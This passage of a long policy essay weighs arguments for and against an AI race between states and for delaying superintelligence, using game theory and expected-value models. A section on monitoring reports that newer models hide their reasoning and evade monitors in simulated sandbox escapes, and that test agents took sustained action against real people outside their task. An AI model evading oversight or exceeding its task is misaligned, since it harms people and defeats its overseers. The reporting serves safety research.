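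Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominance may depend on the size of a lead. A country whose AI has reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft would make such a wide gap hard to keep. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined attacks by powerful states. An intelligence explosion might open the gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

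These arguments extrapolate from wars fought without superintelligence. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reason not to rule out decisive power. But the case for racing requires decisive power to be the expected result of finishing first, and their objection is a poor reason to believe that.

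Even a false belief that AI will give a rival decisive power could start a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection, observes that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to become invincible has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

### Whether the rival will build it regardless

China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence now, but that could change. Ferguson doubts that either the United States or China would accept limits, partly because other countries and private companies have similar ambitions, and partly because he considers reliable verification nearly impossible. He has financial stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups.

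The second premise also requires that the rival's decision not depend on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this, arguing that both American racing and American talk of a race could persuade Chinese leaders that they must race too.

Mueller suggests that China might also be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology. It would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to sabotage them. If the United States raced, China would get AGI sooner too.

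Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the prisoner's dilemma by lowering each state's payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because it may not bring dominance. If the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense of strict dominance. With these payoffs, a state still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival doesn't, so a cautious government would race. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their further claims that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own or penalises cheating.

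They decline to judge whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and add that human extinction may be so much worse than a rival's dominance that even these payoffs make racing look better than it is.

### Whose victory would be worse

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because it could give a government enormous powers of coercion and manipulation. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

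Katzke and Futerman explain that if a system can defeat every foreign army, the company, project leader or security agency that controls it can also overpower the rest of its own country, which makes a coup much easier. A race makes the danger worse because the developers work fast and in secret, so voters and legislators have little chance to decide who should control the system or what orders it should refuse.

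Someone can accept all of this and still hold the third premise, preferring an American victory because a democracy has at least some chance of restraining the people in charge. But the difference between the two victories is smaller than it looks if the winner's political system might not survive the victory. And if the winner loses control of its AI, it makes little difference which country built it.

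How much risk a state should accept to stay ahead of its rival is partly a question of values. In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might accept a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

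### Whether a lead buys safety

The fourth premise answers the objection that racing makes accidents more likely. A country a year ahead could in principle stop for six months to work on alignment and still finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, when rivals' strength is public, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

The first difficulty is that the United States' lead is short. If China is three to seven months behind, the United States could spend at most that much time on safety without losing its lead, assuming nobody steals the leading model.

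The leader must also be willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would treat safety as an important goal, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Companies under pressure may not stop either. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, reported in Kreps and colleagues' collection that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Time for outside testing had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

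Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also reduces the safety work done by the time AI reaches any given level. In their example, a race doubles the speed of AI development, so researchers have half as long to study each frontier model before a more capable one replaces it. A leader would have to use its lead to make up for this lost work before the lead made anyone safer.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true. But much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails. Better models also do little to speed up legislation or agreements between governments.

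### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman object to the argument while accepting its first premise, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They ask what a rival would do if it believed this too. They call the result the Manhattan Trap, because the belief that makes a race seem necessary also makes it extremely dangerous.

An American project that could make China's nuclear deterrent useless would threaten China's survival. China would have reason to steal the technology or, if it could not, to attack the project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

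- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it has no reason to race, and the United States has no need to beat it.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, given the size of the data centres, the power they use and the number of people involved.
- China expects to win. The race must then be close, which leaves no lead to spend on safety.

If AI would let one state dominate every rival, loss of control is also more likely. A system would probably have to improve very fast to dominate even rivals with slightly weaker AI. Researchers would then have little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail. An uncontrolled system could also overpower the army of the state that built it.

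The argument is strongest against people who are confident of the first premise. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but limited advantage can avoid the trap, but also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman too quickly dismiss another way out. A government might race while its rival is still unaware of the danger because it expects the rival to understand later, though it would be gambling on how long the rival stays unaware.

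Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering three dangers. A country that starts a race may be overtaken, since there can be at most one winner and it need not be the United States. The race may also cause a war. Finally, people may lose control of AI, in which case every country loses.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion could produce a similar crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

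War could also start without any state deciding to stop a rival's AI. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Rendall and colleagues add that a country falling behind might be tempted to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

Avoiding a race would not require the United States to stop developing AI. Katzke and Futerman think the country can pursue the broader aim of staying ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

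### Whether speed could make war less likely

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends fast development for a different reason. In her paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments do not know how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Faster development would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions, which could prevent wars caused by misunderstanding.

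Kreps adds the condition that governments must be able to see roughly what their rivals are doing, for example through published test results or the scale of their computing power. She concedes that a country that reveals its work while another hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage.

Most of the benefit in this account seems to come from openness, but a race encourages secrecy. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, there is much less uncertainty to cut short. The crises she cites over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 also count against her argument, because they happened after the atomic bomb had arrived.

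### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to prevent a race without relying on trust, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would start with covert interference or cyberattacks, and could strike the data centres as a last resort. Every state would know this, so none would make the attempt.

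Unlike unilateral restraint, the proposal would let a state hold back without letting its rival win the race. It might also give researchers and governments more time. But it requires states to act before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment after an attack. States must notice the project in time, agree on what counts as a bid for dominance and be able to stop it.

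Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement could last. Better algorithms and chips would gradually let developers do the same work in smaller or more scattered facilities, which are harder to find. Companies will also improve their defences. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes, and a government that misread what was happening in a data centre might start a nuclear war.

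All the main powers would also have to believe in the arrangement. A government that did not think its rivals feared superintelligence would see no reason to expect an attack, and might carry on until it was attacked. The victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to blame, and could retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

Mueller asks how a state can deter attacks on its own AI projects. It can protect them, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals by sharing information or technology. Protection and threats of retaliation would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on. Reassurance would give rivals less reason to attack, but it depends on the cooperation that Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to do without.

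Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell whether deterrence or a race is riskier. They think deterrence is most worth considering if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close.

### When the choice flips

Katzke and Futerman give a simple example of why a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. If an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%, the same government would hold back.

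A fuller comparison has to include the chance of losing the race. Suppose a state values winning at 100, a future in which neither side dominates at 80, its rival's victory at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. These numbers are invented, and so are the following chances:

- If both states race, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise this state wins 70% of the time.
- If both hold back, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise neither dominates.
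- If the rival agrees to hold back but secretly races, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise the rival wins.

The expected values are:

racing = 0.80 × (0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 20) = 60.8

restraint, if the rival complies = 0.95 × 80 = 76

restraint, if the rival cheats = 0.80 × 20 = 16

If the chance of cheating is q, restraint is worth 76 − 60q, which equals 60.8 when q is 0.253. The state should therefore accept mutual restraint if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 25%, and race if it thinks the chance is higher.

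Changing one assumption at a time moves that point:

| Assumption changed | Value of racing | Restraint is better if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25% |
| Racing or cheating brings a 10% chance of catastrophe | 68.4 | 13% |
| Racing or cheating brings a 30% chance of catastrophe | 53.2 | 37% |
| The state would win half the time | 48.0 | 47% |
| The state would win 90% of the time | 73.6 | 4% |
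| The rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe | 56.0 | 26% |
| A future without a dominant state is worth 60 | 60.8 | Never |
| The state always discovers cheating early enough to race on equal terms | 60.8 | 54% |

A state that is confident of winning will accept hardly any risk that its rival will cheat, so the leader is harder to persuade than the rival. The rival, with only a 30% chance of winning, would prefer restraint as long as it thought the leader's chance of cheating was below 68%.

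The choice depends little on how bad the rival's victory would be, although advocates of racing talk about it a great deal. When racing and trusting the rival are equally good options, the state is about as likely to lose either way, so a worse defeat lowers the value of both by about the same amount. The choice depends more on how much better it is to win than to share. If a future without a dominant state is worth less than 64, racing is better even when the rival is certain to comply.

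The chance of cheating also depends on what the rival stands to gain. Suppose the rival has the same values and estimates. It would then expect 80 (0.80 × 100) from cheating in secret and 76 from complying. The two states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and each has good reason to distrust the other. If both put the chance of catastrophe from racing above 24%, cheating is worth less than complying, and they are in a stag hunt.

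Early discovery can also remove the rival's temptation to cheat. If discovery turns secret cheating into an even race, which is worth 48, a one-in-eight chance of being caught is enough at the original 20% risk of catastrophe from racing. But a rival that put that risk at only 5% would still be tempted unless its chance of being caught was more than 50%.

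## Whether a delay would reduce the risk

The comparison of racing with restraint assumed that mutual restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Restraint is worth much less if the extra time does little for safety. A delay helps only if people use the time well and whoever eventually builds the system is about as careful as whoever would have built it sooner. The benefit therefore depends on what people delay, who delays it, when, and for how long.

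Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted several things as a slowdown: funders spending less on AI in general, researchers and money moving from dangerous projects to safer ones, and developers halting one kind of work until they are confident that it is safe. A smaller defence budget would slow AI in general, and might slow safety research too, because it also needs chips and staff. A halt aimed at the most dangerous systems would let medical AI continue. Grace thinks such narrower systems could do a lot for health and longevity, so people would lose less by waiting.

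### The break-even rule

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p without a delay and p′ with one. Count success as 1 and catastrophe as 0, and suppose that the delay uses up a share k of the value of success. The delay pays when

(1 − p′)(1 − k) > 1 − p

which is the same as

p − p′ > k(1 − p) / (1 − k)

The left side is the fall in risk that the delay brings, and the right side is the smallest fall that would justify it.

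One way to estimate k is to count deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the people now alive. If the loss from a year's delay is the share of people who die before AI could save them, k is 0.75%. With p at 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.0075 × 0.8 / 0.9925, or about 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4%.

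| Length of delay | k | Fall needed if p = 5% | If p = 20% | If p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.014% | 0.014 points | 0.012 points | 0.007 points |
| One year | 0.75% | 0.72 points | 0.60 points | 0.38 points |
| Five years | 3.75% | 3.7 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Ten years | 7.5% | Cannot pay | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |

The required fall in risk is smaller when p is large, because people lose less by postponing a success that is less likely to happen. If k is larger than p, no delay is worthwhile, even one that removes the risk completely.

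The rule treats all catastrophes as equally bad. It also assumes that a delay changes only the date of success, although a better-prepared society might benefit more from AI when it came. p′ has to account for other disasters that might happen during the wait. The value of k is partly a moral judgement, so people who agree about the risks may still choose different values for it.

To find the best length of delay, one can apply the rule again each year and keep waiting while another year lowers the risk by more than about k(1 − p). Bostrom credits a version of this to a 2021 model by Binder. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, waiting costs 0.75% a year, and safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk every year:

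| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 20% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 12.8% |
| 10% | 10.5 years | 6.6% |
| 20% | 8.1 years | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.2 years | 1.1% |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 0.3% |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in a fuller model. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves. The best delay is usually less than ten years. But if the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence.

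### What people could do with the time

Grace wrote her essay because people who worried about AI seemed willing to try almost anything except slowing it down. She accepted that humanity probably won't avoid AGI forever and that a huge effort might delay it by only a couple of years, but she still thought this could be worthwhile. Existing work on safety and policy would have more time to produce results. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be useful for the delay to be worthwhile. Relations between governments change often, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread. A year's delay might also persuade people to allow a longer one.

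She also argued that societies slow down valuable technologies all the time, often by more than a year or two. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have kept away from human cloning without an explicit agreement. These examples show that restraint is common, but governments expected few of these technologies to decide a contest between great powers. The examples are therefore weaker evidence that countries would show restraint in the present rivalry.

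The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a much longer slowdown. Two of its members told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, so that society could prepare. On the numbers above, a ten-year delay would have to lower a 20% risk by 6.5 points.

The hardest part to estimate is how much safety research could lower the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development continues at full speed, it takes another 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and the chance of permanently losing control during that time is 75%.

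Gan then asks whether a regulator could cap the danger at roughly 1% a month while delaying development by no more than a year. Without protection, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. If a developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

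One policy that does keep them reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. That is far more than the 0.2-point fall needed to justify a year's delay at a starting risk of 75%. But the scenario bases its estimates of both the danger and the productivity of safety research on the opinions of people who want AI to slow down. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

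### Whether safety work is keeping up

The most recent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before their release. Developers cannot guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, so they commonly use one model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, used 25 expert interviews to assess how this oversight was likely to change. That December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

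The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of these changes. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

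Some safeguards have improved. The time testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours in a later generation of models, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got around the rules of every system they tested. These rules mainly stop people from misusing a model. They offer less protection against a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and monitoring matters most for that risk.

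The December findings are good evidence that safety work is falling behind in at least one important area, but weaker evidence that a delay would let it catch up. If greater capability makes models harder to monitor, slower progress in capability would slow the loss of oversight even if researchers discovered nothing new. Restoring the oversight already lost might take a year or much longer.

The institute has also paused some of its own testing. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It stopped its riskiest hacking tests and committed to restricting the agents' internet access, monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidering the tests' design. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating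 dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause worked because staff knew what had gone wrong and what they had to fix before restarting. Nobody could list the fixes needed for frontier AI as a whole, because nobody yet knows how to solve alignment.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

If chip factories keep working while developers pause, computing power accumulates, and AI may advance very quickly once the pause ends. Researchers call the accumulated capacity a hardware overhang.

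In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Suppose developers stop capability research for a year, then give it the same share of their computing power as they would have without the pause. They resume with four times as much computing power and, based on Gan's equations, finish the 18-month stretch in about 11 months. The pause therefore delays the end by only about five months. It also squeezes the most dangerous advances closer together, leaving people less time to respond to each one.

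There are few historical examples of this. The United States built warships very quickly some years after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed, but it was fighting a world war by then. AI may be different. A reader suggested in a comment on a blog post by AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may depend more on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if nobody is building frontier models.

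The best reply is to keep limits in place after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally uses half its computing power for capability research. After a year's wait, it could follow the original 18-month schedule with only an eighth of its computing power and use much of the rest for safety research. The extra chips would then make the delay more useful, but only if the limits last. If a pause breaks down because one side suspects the other of cheating, both sides will have an unusually large stock of chips and a strong reason to use them.

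### Less careful developers

Another objection, which Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that campaigners for a slowdown have the most influence over developers who already worry about safety, and more influence over the United States than over other countries. If only those developers slow down, the developers who care least about safety may reach AGI first.

Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The catch-up time is presumably longer than the lead because a follower makes slower progress once it has nobody to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose rival is six months behind, and assumes the rival would need 12 months to catch up. Its finding that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the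 rival overtakes it therefore doesn't confirm the estimate.

A delay can be worthwhile even if it makes being overtaken more likely. Suppose careful developers would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and careless ones a 30% risk, and the careless ones have a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then 21%. Suppose also that a one-year delay would cut the careful developers' risk to 15% but let the careless ones catch up. With k at 0.75%, the delay is worthwhile only if the careless developers' chance of finishing first stays below 36%.

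Grace makes a stronger reply using a model in which two developers divide their effort between speed and safety. In her example, a reckless developer puts everything into speed. An unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the reckless developer is also more likely to spoil a good outcome. The other developer's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, because half of its safety work also makes the reckless developer's system safer. This result depends on the reckless developer using that work, and Grace says the model is sensitive to many of its assumptions. She concludes only that it is far from obvious that a careful developer should speed up.

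### Whether to wait until models are stronger

Supporters of racing say that alignment research needs capable models. If so, and if rivals or voters will tolerate only a limited delay, it may be better to save that delay for later. Grace lists this among the arguments for going fast now, and thinks it could go either way.

Amodei of Anthropic has argued that alignment research needs strong models, which is why he wants to slow down now but did not in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the need for strong models is no longer a good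 objection to a pause.

Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Leaving the pause until the end is also risky. Developers would have to recognise the last safe point before they passed it, when AI might be speeding up its own development and each side had the most to gain by continuing. The December findings also suggest that stronger models may be harder to study in one respect, because they reveal less of their reasoning. Gan's model allows late research to be more productive, but a late pause would not protect people from dangers that arise before it starts.

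### Danger from each advance and danger from each year

A delay means more time exposed to existing dangers. Whether that matters depends on where most of the risk comes from. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes two sources: state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains at a dangerous level of technology, and transition risk, which comes from making an advance. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is the same writer who argued for racing.

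Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If the passage takes ten years, the total risk is about 10%. If it takes five, the risk is about 5%. Going faster brings the danger sooner but reduces the total risk, provided that the next stage is safer. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the 1% yearly risk would continue until a catastrophe eventually happened.

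Transition risk, by contrast, comes from each advance. If the same passage consists of ten advances, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% at any speed. A delay then helps only if people use it to make the advances safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two by letting the danger in any year grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The total risk from passing through a given range is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1:

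| ζ | What it means | Doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Danger depends only on the level of technology | Halves the total |
| 1 | Each advance carries a fixed danger | Changes nothing |
| 2 | Each advance is more dangerous when people hurry | Doubles the total |

An AI race that cuts safety testing from months to days looks more like the last row than the first.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make an economic argument for speed. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as a society develops, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. In their example, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of their revised *Existential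 Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

The result for state risk assumes that all technology speeds up together, including the technology that makes people safer. Military rivalry speeds up only some kinds, which weakens the case for faster AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve at a rate that faster technology cannot change. In that example, speeding up the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. If alignment research and new laws take a certain number of years however fast AI advances, the example fits AI better than their main model does.

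State risk is still a reason to be careful about when to pause. Suppose existing AI systems have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a year of research would cut the risk of the next big advance from 15% to 12%. Pausing for the year gives a total risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.88, or 13.8%, which is 1.2 points lower than going ahead. The research cuts the risk of the advance by 3 points, nearly twice the 1.7 points needed to break even. If existing systems have a 3% chance instead, the total is 14.6%, and the pause lowers the risk by only 0.4 points. It would be safer to pause before such systems exist.

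Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a delay lets the risk from these dangers accumulate, while a safe superintelligence might end them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs them against the risk from AI, and its author was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a few per cent of AI risk. But if these dangers add a risk of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative figure, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay rises only from 0.60 to 0.69 percentage points. If the delay comes from better relations between states, war should also become less likely during it.

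Rivalry between states is also a problem for the economic argument for speed. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can make states spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a single planner who weighs consumption against safety and has no enemies. They acknowledge that bad enough policy can reverse their result if it lasts.

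## How the verdict on delay changes with values

Suppose everyone agrees that building superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe (p), and that waiting a year would lower the risk to 19% (p′). They may still disagree about whether to wait. Under the break-even rule, a delay is worthwhile when p − p′ is greater than k(1 − p) / (1 − k). Evidence can in principle settle p and p′, but k, the share of success's value lost to the delay, depends on what people value. The rule also gives success a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, and some people would choose other numbers.

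### All future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² calculations a second out of each. If running a human mind takes 10¹⁷ calculations a second, those stars could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. A century's delay would therefore mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for every second. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate, which assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, and still got a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

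Bostrom nevertheless concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute share of what they could support, while extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This makes k for a single year about one in a billion. With p at 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point. According to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use the term to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

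The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that each counts in full regardless of how many there are, and that their timing doesn't matter. Bostrom thought the conclusion could survive some discounting of later lives, but a constant discount rate weakens it considerably. If the future loses 0.1% of its value for every year of delay, k is a million times as large as before, and a year's delay has to lower the risk by 0.08 points.

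Continuing danger has the same effect as discounting. If humanity still faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year after building safe AI, it could expect to last only another thousand years or so, and k would again be about 0.1%. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this kind of objection, arguing that preventing a catastrophe now has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to almost nothing. The belief that it will is known as the time of perils hypothesis. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online digest of his paper, Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is Aschenbrenner's, that richer societies will spend more on safety. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the danger comes from consumption, when new technology is the more plausible cause.

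Even 0.08 points is a small reduction to require. People who count all future lives have more reason to worry that a pause might never end. Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. If a pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, k is 1%, the same as for a delay of ten million years. The pause then has to lower the risk by 0.8 points.

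### Existing people

Many people doubt that failing to create someone is a loss to anybody. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be good or bad only for people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the 10³⁸ people who would never exist don't add to the loss. For a year's delay, k is then 0.75%, the share of people now alive who die in a year, and a starting risk of 20% has to fall by 0.60 percentage points to justify the delay.

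Someone who thinks only of their own survival would use their own chance of dying instead:

| Person | Chance of dying in the next year (k) | Fall in risk needed if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Average person | 0.75% | 0.60 points |
| American in their mid-seventies | about 3% | 2.5 points |
| Patient with a one-in-five chance of dying | 20% | 20 points |

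The patient should accept a year's delay only if it would remove the risk completely.

Bostrom works through this view in detail in his 2026 paper on timing. His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. In the break-even rule, never building it means p′ is zero but k is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, p would have to be below 33%.

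Bostrom then allows for waiting. The risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if this is negative.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because an average of 40 years left implies a yearly risk of 1 in 40 if the risk never changes. But real people mostly die old. The assumption would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year of a delay instead of the actual 62 million. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the error matters less for very long delays, but it makes short ones look too costly. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delays are:

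| Share of remaining risk removed each year | If 2.5% of people die each year (Bostrom) | If 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10.7 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends a good deal on a simplifying assumption about death rates, at least when safety work is slow. Most delays in the last column are slightly longer than under the break-even rule, because the column's formula also counts the years people live while they wait.

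Bostrom also varies the discount rate and how good life after superintelligence would be. Discounting later years by 3% a year favours a longer wait if that life would be no better than life now, because most of the extra centuries are far away and death in a catastrophe would be soon. If life would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch. But with 3% discounting, Bostrom's death rate and safety work that removes 20% of the risk each year, people should wait whenever the risk of catastrophe is above about 20%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

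The verdict also changes if some people's interests count for more. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and often less time to wait, so this extra weight raises k. The view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life would lower k. Bostrom considers this "full cup" view but rejects it, citing a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

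Bostrom favours a brief pause before deployment based on more elaborate models, in which safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In these models, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and less if tests of the system go well.

### Replies to Bostrom

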